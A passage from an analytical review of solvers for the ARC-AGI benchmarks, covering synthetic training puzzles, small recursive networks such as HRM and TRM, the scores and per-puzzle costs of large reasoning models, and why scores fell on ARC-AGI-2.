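2. A language model writes the two functions for the new description, using the most similar seeds as a guide.
3. A computer runs the functions to produce input and output grids.

A seed about sliding and another about recolouring might lead to a puzzle in which cells slide right and then change colour if they touch the edge. The input function matters because random grids would often be useless. A puzzle about filling holes, for instance, needs shapes with holes.

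This process produced 200,000 puzzles. Li and colleagues then made a second collection of 400,000 by adding their earlier synthetic puzzles and some from RE-ARC. With the larger collection, BARC's combined score rose from 43.25% to 56.75%. That collection was also more varied, so size may not be the only reason for the improvement. Writing more seeds helped much less than generating more puzzles from the same seeds.

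More puzzles do not always help, though. Akyürek and colleagues had GPT-4 models write 6,426 puzzle generators, but their solver did better after test-time training when they left out the puzzles these produced. This may be because some of those puzzles had no simple rule that the team could find.

### The 2025 winners

NVARC's 2025 entry relied mainly on synthetic puzzles. The team, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget of the chip company Nvidia, used a series of prompts to generate text and then built puzzles from it. They trained a model that, according to Nvidia, had 4 billion parameters, half as many as the ARChitects' 2024 model. The rest of the entry consisted of improved versions of the ARChitects' 2024 method and the Tiny Recursive Model.

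Vahdati and colleagues give two figures for the number of NVARC's synthetic puzzles, 103,000 and 266,000. The first is safer because it matches NVARC's own description of the data. The larger figure may include puzzles from other collections.

The ARChitects changed their model instead. Chollet and colleagues describe the team's 2025 entry as a masked-diffusion language model that accounts for the grid's two dimensions and repeatedly refines its own answers. Such a model is trained to fill in hidden cells. To solve a puzzle, it can start with every output cell hidden, fill them all in, and then revise the lowest-confidence cells using the rest of the grid.

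Masked diffusion addresses a weakness that Franzen and colleagues had pointed out in their earlier system. A model that writes from left to right has to fill in the first cell before working out the others, and cannot change it later. In the sliding puzzle, it might write 0 0 at the start of the top row and then have no room for both coloured cells. A masked-diffusion model can put the 7 in the last cell and then rewrite the middle cell to add the missing 6. The ARChitects kept the idea of scoring each answer from several views.

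Chollet and colleagues write that the new model did much better than the team's 2024 system. It still finished behind NVARC, which used a descendant of the 2024 system, so the older design had plenty of room for improvement. The result doesn't show that left-to-right writing is the better method, because NVARC also had its own synthetic puzzles and a second network.

### Coverage or reasoning?

If a solver has trained on 100,000 synthetic puzzles, its training may have covered most of the rules it will need. Its score would then mainly reflect how well the team guessed what the hidden puzzles would be like. Chollet and colleagues have a similar worry about commercial models, arguing that keeping the test puzzles secret is not enough if they are too similar to the public ones.

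The usual reply is that the hidden puzzles have new rules. They may share elements with the training puzzles, but *ARC-AGI 2025* warns that a solver fitted too closely to the training set could score zero on them. The large gains from test-time training seem to support this reply, since a model that already had the right rule should gain little from more training.

But practice can also help a model apply a rule it already has. Cole and Osman note that their model sometimes found the right rule but still got a cell or two wrong, and that test-time training reduces such errors. The training may also help the model pick the right rule from many familiar ones. A rise from 13% to 39% could come from any mix of these effects, so it cannot show that the model learned rules it had never seen.

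Li and colleagues ask whether training on 400,000 puzzles is cheating. They answer that their real training data is the 160 seeds, and that the rest is computation done in advance.

The paper's numbers show that this answer undercounts what went into the system. When GPT-4 replaced a weaker model for writing the puzzle descriptions, the induction score rose from 11% to 19%, though the number of synthetic puzzles stayed the same. The language model therefore supplied useful knowledge, as did a hand-written library for tasks such as finding symmetries. Chollet's formula would count all of this as priors or experience.

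Franzen and colleagues trained only on RE-ARC to limit "conceptual leakage", in which synthetic puzzles happen to contain the same ideas as the evaluation puzzles. They scored 71.6% without a large collection of new rules. Li and colleagues say that Franzen's team also benefited from BARC's data in its 2024 contest work, so this applies to the published experiments but perhaps not to the contest entry.

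VARC's results support the same conclusion. When Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck trained it from scratch on each evaluation puzzle alone, it solved 35.5% of them. First training it on the official training puzzles raised the best score to 40.0%. The original VARC, which also trained on several hundred thousand RE-ARC examples, scored 54.5%. The set-ups differ somewhat, but RE-ARC adds no rules to those in the training puzzles, so wider coverage of rules cannot explain the higher score. Extra practice on the same rules apparently made the network better at learning new ones.

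Coverage explains only part of the success of these solvers on ARC-AGI-1. Its role in NVARC's winning score on ARC-AGI-2 is less clear, because that score reflects the whole system and does not isolate the effect of the synthetic puzzles. A good test would be to remove every synthetic puzzle whose rule resembles one in the public evaluation set, retrain the model and see how far its score falls. Nguyen and Trinh's synthetic puzzles did not beat 1,920 real ones, which suggests that a large supply of new rules is not enough by itself.

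## Small networks trained only on ARC puzzles

The ARChitects and NVARC started from language models with billions of parameters, already trained on large amounts of text. In 2025, several researchers instead started from very small networks with random weights and trained them only on ARC-style puzzles. These networks solved between a fifth and almost half of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

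### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a network of the same name (HRM) with 27 million parameters. An ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it answers. Language models get around this by writing out their reasoning. HRM instead reuses the same layers many times and keeps its intermediate results as numbers.

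HRM has two modules, which Wang and colleagues compare to fast and slow processing in the brain. The low-level module updates its state at every step. The high-level module updates only after multiple low-level steps (two in the experiments), and its new state guides the next round of low-level steps. After two rounds, HRM reads a complete output grid from the high-level state.

An outer loop repeats this process up to 16 times, and each pass starts from the state where the previous one ended. After each training pass, the algorithm compares the resulting grid with the correct one and adjusts the weights.

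The network processes each of a puzzle's examples separately. It receives one input grid and a label for the puzzle, and it has to predict the output grid. The label is a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the weights. In the sliding puzzle, the network would have to learn to move a grid's cells to the right when it receives that puzzle's label.

HRM therefore has to train on the example pairs of the puzzles it will be tested on, which is a form of test-time training. Wang and colleagues trained it on the pairs from the 400 public evaluation puzzles, together with the 400 training puzzles and 160 from ConceptARC. They made about 1,000 augmented variants of each puzzle and submitted the two most common answers across the variants.

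HRM scored 40.3% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. Wang and colleagues compared this with 34.5% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its highest setting. But they took that figure from the official leaderboard, which uses the semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on that set, slightly below o3-mini. HRM's apparent lead came from comparing scores on different puzzles. The semi-private set has only 100 puzzles, so the difference there is too small to rank the two models.

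The foundation considered 32% impressive for such a small model and argued that a badly overfitted one might have dropped to 10% or less. HRM scored 2% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

### Which parts produced HRM's score

ARC Prize then tested HRM on the public evaluation puzzles, removing or replacing one part at a time. The two-speed design mattered little. When an ordinary transformer of the same size replaced it and everything else stayed the same, the score came within about 5 points of HRM's, although nobody had tuned the transformer's settings. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

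The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using extra passes during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one when answering scored over 15 points more than a network trained with only one.

These results seem to conflict with a test by Wang and colleagues, in which a transformer scored 21%, about half of HRM's score. They say HRM adds both the hierarchy and a mechanism for deciding when to stop repeating, so their transformer probably had no outer loop. ARC Prize's version of HRM scored 19% with one pass, which fits this explanation. If their transformer had no loop, Wang and colleagues mostly measured the effect of the loop and credited it to the hierarchy.

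Wang and colleagues also found that, after training on Sudoku, the high-level state varied along about three times as many dimensions as the low-level one, similar to the ratio between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. They acknowledged that this similarity was only a correlation. It is a weak explanation of the ARC score, because a network without the two levels did nearly as well.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

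Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept the outer loop and simplified nearly everything else. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It works with three quantities: x is the input grid with its label, y is the current answer, and z is a set of working notes that do not correspond to any grid. Each improvement step goes as follows:

1. The network updates its notes six times: z ← f(x, y, z).
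2. It uses the notes to revise the answer once: y ← g(y, z).
3. It repeats these two stages twice more, making three rounds in all.
4. An output layer turns y into a grid. During training, the algorithm compares this grid with the correct one and adjusts the weights.
5. The next improvement step starts from the current y and z. There are up to 16 such steps.

The functions f and g are the same network. It receives x when it updates the notes but not when it revises the answer, and this difference is enough to indicate which task to perform. Each improvement step passes the data through 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers, so 16 steps pass it through 672 layers using only two layers' weights.

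In the sliding puzzle, the top row of y might first be 0 0 7. The notes can record that a 6 is missing, and the next revision can change the row to 0 6 7.

TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, both on the public evaluation sets. In the same comparison HRM had 40.3% and 5.0%.

Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested the individual design choices, but on difficult Sudokus instead of ARC puzzles:

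| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Full TRM | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for f and g | 82.4% |
| Four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| Training signal passes back through only the last updates, as in HRM | 56.5% |

Surprisingly, the larger networks did worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that they overfit when training data are scarce, but says no theory supports this. The Sudoku results may be a poor guide to ARC. The full TRM in the table has no attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer relate any cell to any other, and it scored only 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1. The 44.6% came from a version with attention, which solved 74.7% of the Sudokus.

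### CompressARC and description length

HRM and TRM learn from hundreds of puzzles at once. CompressARC, which Liao and Gu (2025) describe in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, trains a new 76,000-parameter network on each puzzle and uses no other data.

Like AlexNot, CompressARC treats solving a puzzle as compressing it. It aims to find the shortest computer program that prints the whole puzzle, including some grid in place of the missing test output. If that program uses the puzzle's rule to save space, the grid it prints for the missing output should follow the rule.

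Searching through all programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu fixed the program's general form. It draws random numbers z, feeds them to a neural network, and gets a probability for each colour in each cell. It then needs some further information to correct the cells that the network predicts badly. Training minimises

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(network's predictions, known grids)

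Here N(0, I) is the standard bell-curve distribution for z, and N(μ, Σ) is the distribution that training selects for this puzzle. The first term measures the information needed to move z from the standard distribution to the selected one. The second measures the information needed to turn the network's predictions into the exact known grids. The test output is unknown, so it adds nothing to either term. L is only a rough estimate of the program's length because it leaves out the network's weights, which the program would also have to contain.

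Training adjusts μ, Σ and the weights together. In one puzzle that Liao and Gu examined, lines divide a grid into boxes, and the colour of each outer box depends on its side of the grid. After 50 training steps, the network had copied the dividing lines into its answer. By 200 steps it was filling the boxes with blobs of colour, and by 350 it had matched most colours to the correct sides. Of the 18 parts of z, 14 had lost almost all their information. The other four held the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person might describe the rule.

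Liao and Gu call this a lucky run, because the part with the colour table almost vanished too. In some repeats, one of the four parts did vanish, and the network then usually failed to find the answer.

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 34.75% of the training puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

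CompressARC starts without data, so in Chollet's terms it has almost no experience, but it does have substantial priors. Liao and Gu designed the network so that rotating, reflecting or recolouring a puzzle changes the answer in the same way, which other solvers have to learn from augmented data. It also has built-in operations such as shifting a grid by one cell, and Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to help them choose such features. A standard image network that trained on one puzzle at a time solved only 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles.

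### A plain transformer for 67 cents

Early results made recurrence seem essential. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), a paper on a related network, repeats the view that HRM's gains came largely from recurrence. In March 2026, the developer Vakde challenged this view in the blog post *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, after training an eight-layer transformer without recurrence that matched TRM's score on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set. The model also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2, though Vakde does not name the puzzle set.

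The 67 cents covers both training and answering, which together took about an hour and a half on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. TRM needed nearly 200 times as many GPU-hours, running for about three days on four H100 data-centre GPUs.

Vakde's model also uses puzzle labels, augmentation and training on the evaluation puzzles' examples. Three tests show how much it depends on its design:

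| Version of Vakde's model | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation |
|---|---|
| Full model | 44% |
| No puzzle labels | 24% |
| Cells numbered in one long line instead of by their place in the grid | 24% |
| Separate training for each puzzle | 20% |

The 24% without labels is surprising, because the network then has only the test input from which to work out which rule to apply. Presumably it can recognise many puzzles by their distinctive grids.

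In ARC Prize's tests, the recursive outer loop doubled the score of an otherwise identical network, which is strong evidence that it helped HRM. Vakde's model shows that better training and a better representation of the grid can achieve as much without recursion.

### Parameters, data and computing

These networks can score about 45% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 without billions of parameters or text from the internet. It is more doubtful that they use little of every resource.

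The parameter counts omit the labels. TRM gives a separate label of 512 numbers to every augmented variant of every puzzle. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 variants of each, the labels hold up to about 490 million numbers, or 70 times the size of the network. Vakde calls the 7-million figure misleading for this reason and suggests that the labels make TRM more like a lookup table. Since TRM uses only one label for each prediction, 7 million is a fair count of the weights that do the computing, but it is a poor measure of how much the system stores.

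Augmentation also makes "about 1,000 training examples" an understatement. The variants contain no new rules, but training on them teaches the network that orientation and the choice of colours rarely matter, which is knowledge that people supplied. ARC Prize found that HRM did not need the full thousand variants per puzzle, since 300 gave nearly the best score and even 30 came within about 4% of it.

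It is harder to judge how much the networks gain from training on many puzzles together. When ARC Prize trained HRM on the examples of the 400 evaluation puzzles alone, its score fell only from 41% to 31%. The foundation concluded that learning from other puzzles has limited benefits and that most of the performance comes from memorising solutions to the puzzles in the test. But for each puzzle, HRM could still learn from the 399 other evaluation puzzles. Vakde's model lost more than half its score when it trained on each puzzle separately, so training on them together seems to matter a great deal for that model. The image-based network VARC still solved 35.5% under the same restriction, which suggests that the loss depends on the network and on how long it trains.

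The labels also prevent HRM from attempting a new puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's label, whereas a language model can read a new puzzle in its prompt and answer at once. *How to Train Your HRM* investigates a partial remedy, in which HRM trains on the available puzzles beforehand and needs only a shorter round of training during the test.

Small networks are not necessarily cheap to run. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reusing the same weights saves parameters but hardly any computation, and that voting over many variants adds more. HRM's official run on 100 semi-private puzzles cost $148.50, including training. Vakde's model handled 400 puzzles for less than a dollar, so the approach does not require the high cost of the early designs.

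### The 76-million-parameter entry

On ARC-AGI-2, none of these networks reached 8%. In December 2026, Faisal reported that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That model has a thousand times as many parameters as CompressARC and about eleven times as many as TRM's network.

Faisal presumably means Kaggle's live ranking. If so, the score is more impressive than the earlier ones because it comes from hidden puzzles. It is also about 8 points above NVARC's best reported 2025 score, which came from a model about 50 times as large. Lucky submissions alone would rarely produce a gap that wide.

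Faisal does not name the model's authors or its method, so it is unclear what the score shows about scale. "Trained from scratch" means that the weights started out random, but the team may still have used hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles, perhaps written by a much larger language model. The small network would then have relied on large resources. If it trained only on the official puzzles, its score would be the best evidence so far that small networks can handle the harder version. Nguyen and Trinh's much larger pretrained model still scored higher under the same limits, at 56.67%.

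## Large reasoning models and the price of a solved puzzle

The small networks solve fewer than half of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Some large commercial language models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, now solve nearly all of them.

In the sliding puzzle, such a model might first write that each row is mirrored, check this against the second example, and notice that the 4 would stay in the middle. It would then drop the idea, try sliding, check again, and apply the new rule to the test grid. This resembles Berman's search through English instructions, except that one model does all of it in a single stretch of text. ARC Prize's testing policy does not allow these models to run code on the grid puzzles, so a model can also make mistakes while checking its own work.

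### The o3 preview

GPT-4o, which answers without this kind of reasoning, scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024 OpenAI let the foundation test a preview of a reasoning model called o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs on the 100 semi-private puzzles:

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens | Cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
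| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

A sample is one complete attempt. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, a mid-2025 review, explains that systems of this kind run many chains of reasoning in parallel and choose an answer by voting or a similar method.

Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the second run cost more only because it took about 170 times as many samples. It solved 11.8 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or about $38,000 for each additional puzzle.

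Chollet called the result a breakthrough. In his view, earlier language models could only retrieve patterns they had memorised, while o3 could combine them into a new procedure for a new puzzle. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning while a second model evaluates them, much as game-playing programs search through moves. OpenAI had not published the design. The token counts fit this guess, but they also fit a simpler design in which the model makes independent attempts and a vote among them selects the answer.

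He also argued that GPT-4 could not have reached such scores with any amount of computing. Greenblatt's estimates support this in practice. His solver would have needed about 2 million GPT-4o programs per puzzle to reach 70%, while o3 passed 70% with six attempts. The comparison slightly favours o3, because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles.

The dollar figures are less reliable than the scores because OpenAI never sold the preview. The foundation had to estimate costs from another model's token price, and it has twice changed which price it uses. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* recorded an original price of $6,677 for the six-sample run on the 400 public puzzles, which works out to $60 per million tokens. The mid-2025 review used a rate about ten times as high, and the current figures use $80. The estimate for the same semi-private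 run therefore went from about $20 per puzzle to $200 and then to $26.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

The version of o3 released in April 2025 scored much lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right.

The foundation correctly warned that the 82% was misleading, because the answers returned first were more often correct. A later test at high effort, reported in the mid-2025 review, produced a score of 60.8%.

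OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model. It could read images, had less computing power available for each question, and had extra training for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles, though its training data probably included some from the internet. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, and the published tests do not separate their effects.

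The released model was also far cheaper, at $0.50 per puzzle for a score of about 60%. That was the realistic choice for a buyer in 2025, while the 87.5% score from December showed what heavy spending could do.

### Scores and prices up to late 2026

Scores passed the preview's record a year later, at a small fraction of its price. The table gives semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-1:

| Model | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
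|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | mid-2025 | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | by early 2026 | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | early 2026 | 96.0% | $7.17 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 94.5% | $0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The GPT-5 figures come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, and those for the next four models come from Vahdati and colleagues.

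The last two models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. In the mid-2025 review, the best-known open reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, scored 15.8% at six cents per puzzle. About a year later, ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026) reported 94.5%, a record for open models at the time, and ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reported 89.0% at two cents per puzzle. The 89.0% score is slightly higher than that of the preview's 1,024-sample run, at roughly one two-hundred-thousandth of the price.

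Qwen3.8-27B, the open model that Nguyen and Trinh ran on the Kaggle contest machine, scored 87.5%, exactly the same as that run.

The record has not changed since June 2026. ARC Prize lists ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that all scored 98.5%, including GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. Each lost the equivalent of one and a half puzzles. Random mistakes would be unlikely to produce ten identical scores, so the entries probably fail on the same puzzles, perhaps because those are ambiguous or faulty. The puzzles are secret, so outsiders cannot check this. The two people who tried the private set did about as well, so ARC-AGI-1 can no longer separate the best models from each other or from able people.

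### Where the 390-fold saving came from

Vahdati and colleagues write that the cost of a top score fell 390-fold in one year, from $4,560 for the preview's 1,024-sample run to $11.64 for GPT-5.2 Pro. But the preview was never on sale, so the ratio depends on the price chosen for it. The ratio would be about 290 with the token price that ARC Prize first used, and about 2,900 with the token price from mid-2025.

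They attribute most of the saving to fewer samples and conclude that it came from engineering rather than better reasoning. Between the two o3 runs, going from 1,024 samples to six cuts the price by a factor of 170. Going from the six-sample run to GPT-5.2 Pro cuts it by a further factor of 2.3. By this measure, fewer samples account for nearly all of the 390-fold reduction.

However, GPT-5.2 Pro also scored higher. It solved 90.5% of the puzzles, while the preview solved 75.7% with six samples. Running fewer samples makes a system cheaper, but it does not raise its score by 15 points. GPT-5.2 Pro must have got more out of each dollar in some other way, and better reasoning is the obvious candidate.

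Companies do not disclose how many attempts models such as GPT-5.2 Pro make before answering. If GPT-5.2 Pro's tokens cost the same $80 per million, $11.64 would pay for about 145,000 tokens, fewer than the preview used in three attempts. At a higher token price, GPT-5.2 Pro would have used even fewer.

Cheaper models are a better test because taking fewer samples can't fully explain their savings. Gemini 3 Flash cost about 160 times less than the six-sample run and scored 9 points higher. Going from six samples to one would cut the cost by at most a factor of six, which leaves a factor of about 26 unexplained. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the unexplained factor is more than 200. The remaining savings must come from cheaper tokens, shorter reasoning, or both.

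In April 2025, o3 cost $2.52 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle at medium effort. By the mid-2025 review, it cost $0.83 at high effort, even though ARC Prize had found that high effort used more tokens than medium on the same puzzles. The price per token must therefore have fallen by about two-thirds or more, a saving unrelated to how the model reasoned.

The length of reasoning varies even more. ARC Prize describes a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think with 138,000. A model that recognises an easy puzzle and stops early can use far fewer tokens, though one example does not show how often this happens.

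Retail prices also include the company's profit or loss. The Decoder reported that o4-mini scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1 at about five cents per puzzle, while the older o1-pro cost about $11 per puzzle for a similar score. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that 220-fold difference comes from cheaper computing and how much from a high markup on o1-pro.

### What ten times the money buys

Vahdati and colleagues also fit a formula to the systems that report their costs:

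accuracy = α + β × log₁₀(cost per task), with β ≈ 0.15

Each tenfold increase in cost would then add 15 percentage points. The fit is based on only ten systems. The most expensive cost $44 per puzzle, so the fit does not cover the preview's 1,024-sample run.

The preview's results give a much lower rate. Its score rose by 11.8 points while its price rose by about 2.2 orders of magnitude, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. The rate also differs for other systems. Greenblatt's gain of 3 points per doubling, for example, equals about 10 points per tenfold increase.

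For Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, the rate changes along the way. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on ARC-AGI-1:

| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 |
| Max | 92.5% | $2.33 |

From low to medium effort, the model's score rose 3.5 points and its cost rose 36%, a rate of about 26 points per tenfold increase in cost. From high to max, the score rose half a point and the cost more than doubled, a rate of 1.4 points per tenfold increase. These are single runs on 100 puzzles, so the exact rates mean little, but ARC Prize describes the same flattening as typical of reasoning models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), for example, reports a score of 97.5% for that model at both high and max effort.

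A curve like this shows one system's score as more is spent on the same puzzles. It has to flatten, because easy puzzles are solved first and no score can exceed 100%. A line across systems compares different models. The more expensive ones are often larger or better trained, so some of the improvement along the line comes from better models rather than more spending.

The survey's figure of 15 points per tenfold increase in cost nevertheless describes the systems available in mid-2025 fairly well. A straight line through the 14 systems in ARC Prize's table from that time rises by about 16 points per tenfold increase. But more expensive systems did not always score higher. o3-pro cost eight times as much as o3 and scored 1.5 points less, and Claude Opus 4 cost over three times as much as Claude Sonnet 4 and scored 4 points less.

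The line also moves quickly. In mid-2025 it would have predicted a score of about 33% for a system that costs $0.17 per puzzle and 18% for one that costs $0.02. Gemini 3 Flash later scored 84.7% at $0.17, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 89.0% at $0.02. Over this period, switching to a newer model raised scores far more than spending ten times as much would have.

Vahdati and colleagues conclude from their formula that reaching 100% by spending more would be "economically prohibitive". But extending their own slope from GPT-5.2 Pro's 90.5% gives a cost of only about $50 per puzzle, roughly four times what GPT-5.2 Pro cost. The preview's slope does give a prohibitive cost, about $1 million per puzzle. Neither extrapolation is very reliable, since Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 96.0% for less than GPT-5.2 Pro had cost.

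### Are people still cheaper?

Vahdati and colleagues estimate that paying a person to solve a puzzle costs $0.30 to $0.60, assuming one to two minutes of work at the median wage. These figures imply a wage of about $18 an hour.

The estimate is low because it covers only working time on each attempt, and many attempts fail. At people's average success rate of about 60%, each solved puzzle costs between $0.50 and $1. People also need time to draw their answers. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, attempts at the easier training puzzles took over four minutes, which would cost about $1.20 at the same wage. Researchers actually paid about $2 per puzzle in that study and roughly $5 at ARC Prize.

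At $26 per puzzle, the six-sample preview cost between 5 and 90 times as much as a person, depending on the estimate of human cost. Vahdati and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that AI systems still cost 10 to 100 times as much as people for comparable performance, and 20 to 40 times as much for the most efficient leading models. The second range matches GPT-5.2 Pro's price. But in their own data, Opus 4.6 cost only three to six times the human estimate, and Gemini 3 Flash cost less than a person.

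By July 2026 the general claim was wrong for ARC-AGI-1. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 15 to 30 times less than the survey's human estimate and solved a larger share of the puzzles than the average person. Kimi K3 cost $0.77, which was a little more than that estimate but less than either group of researchers had paid people.

It is less clear whether people are still cheaper at the highest scores. ARC Prize's results table lists no prices for the systems at 98.5%, and Deep Think's 96.0% cost $7.17, more than any human figure here. But someone who needs nearly every puzzle solved would have to find unusually able people, who might charge more than the median wage.

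Vahdati and colleagues make a similar comparison for energy. A brain running at 20 watts for two minutes uses 2,400 joules, and they estimate that AI systems use one million to ten million times as much. The low end of that range is about 670 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $67 per puzzle at an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour. That is nearly six times the full price of GPT-5.2 Pro, so the estimate could only fit something like the preview's 1,024-sample run. V4 Flash's price of two cents per puzzle would buy about 0.2 kilowatt-hours, so unless DeepSeek sells its model at a loss, V4 Flash uses at most about 300 times as much energy per puzzle as a brain.

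## Why scores fell on ARC-AGI-2 and what closed the gap

ARC-AGI-2 has the same grid format and scoring as ARC-AGI-1, but almost every solver did much worse on it when it came out in March 2025. By December 2026 the best systems had closed nearly all of the gap. The puzzles had not changed, so the solvers must have improved, though how they improved is less clear.

### A puzzle with a key, a context and a chain of steps

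The invented puzzle below adds three of the features that the designers of ARC-AGI-2 favoured to the sliding puzzle from earlier:

```
Example 1                 Example 2                 Test

5 2 3 4      5 2 3 4      7 1 6 5      7 1 6 5      4 8 3 5
0 3 2 2  ->  4 0 0 0      6 0 6 0  ->  0 0 0 1      8 3 3 0  ->  ?
0 2 0 4      2 4 0 0      6 1 0 0      0 0 6 1      0 3 0 8
```

The top row is a key and never changes. The cells below it slide towards the side where the key has its 5. When two cells of the same colour meet in a row, they merge into one cell of the next colour in the key, counting away from the 5. In Example 1, two 2s make a 3, and two 3s make a 4.

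In the test, the 5 is on the right, so the cells slide right. The two 3s in the middle row merge into an 8 at the edge. The other 8 slides up against it, and the two 8s merge into a 4:

```
4 8 3 5
0 0 0 4
0 0 3 8
```

The puzzle defines what its symbols mean, and two 3s make a 4 in Example 1 but an 8 in the test. The direction of sliding depends on context, namely the position of the 5. The steps also depend on each other. The 8 starts next to a 3 and cannot merge with it, so a solver has to work out what happens to the 3s before it can work out what happens to the 8. A solver that merges only once gets 0 0 8 8 and fails the whole puzzle, because ARC-AGI-2 gives no partial credit.

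Real ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are also bigger. Nguyen and Trinh measured a median of 361 cells per input grid in the public evaluation set, compared with 100 in the training set, where most puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1. The evaluation grids contain about twice as many separate shapes.

Their records of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that reasons at length, show how this affects a solver. With two attempts, the model solved 89% of the test grids in the training set but only 49% of those in the evaluation set. It produced a correct solution of at most 16,000 tokens for 619 of 935 training grids, but for only 4 of 113 evaluation grids. The model may have already seen more of the training puzzles than of the evaluation puzzles, which would exaggerate the contrast.

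In many failed attempts, the model ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning, which accounts for some of the fall in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. In one test on the evaluation set, the model was still reasoning when it reached its limit of 64,000 tokens in 168 of 344 attempts. The software then forced it to answer, and only 14 of those answers were right. A higher limit would not have corrected all the others, because models also reason longest on puzzles they do not understand.

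### Did every kind of solver fall by the same factor?

Vahdati and colleagues explain the fall differently. They report that program synthesis, neural networks and hybrids of the two all scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and they take this shared drop as a sign of "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization", the ability to combine familiar rules in new ways. If they are right, no existing approach could close the gap without some new ability.

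The table tests the claim on six systems from the survey, two other small networks and people. The score ratio is the ARC-AGI-1 score divided by the ARC-AGI-2 score. The failure ratio is the share of puzzles missed on ARC-AGI-2 divided by the share missed on ARC-AGI-1.

| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Score ratio | Failure ratio | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berman, English | 79.6% | 29.4% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 32% |
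| Pang | 77.1% | 26.0% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 27% |
| HRM | 40.3% | 5.0% | 8.1 | 1.6 | 1% |
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% | 5.7 | 1.7 | 2% |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | 7% | 6.3 | 1.7 | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% | 1.7 | 4.8 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 1.4 | 4.5 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | 84.6% | 1.1 | 3.9 | 82% |
| People, average | 60.2% | about 60% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8% |

Only the scores of Berman's and Pang's solvers fell by a factor of two to three, and both are the same kind of solver, using a language model to evolve candidate rules. The small networks' scores fell by a factor of about six to eight, while Gemini 3 Deep Think lost only an eighth of its score. The survey therefore misdescribed its own data when it was published, before any of the later results appeared.

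The systems rank differently by failure ratio than by score. Deep Think had the mildest fall in the table by score, but it missed nearly four times as large a share of the puzzles on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1. HRM had the worst fall by score and the mildest by failures.

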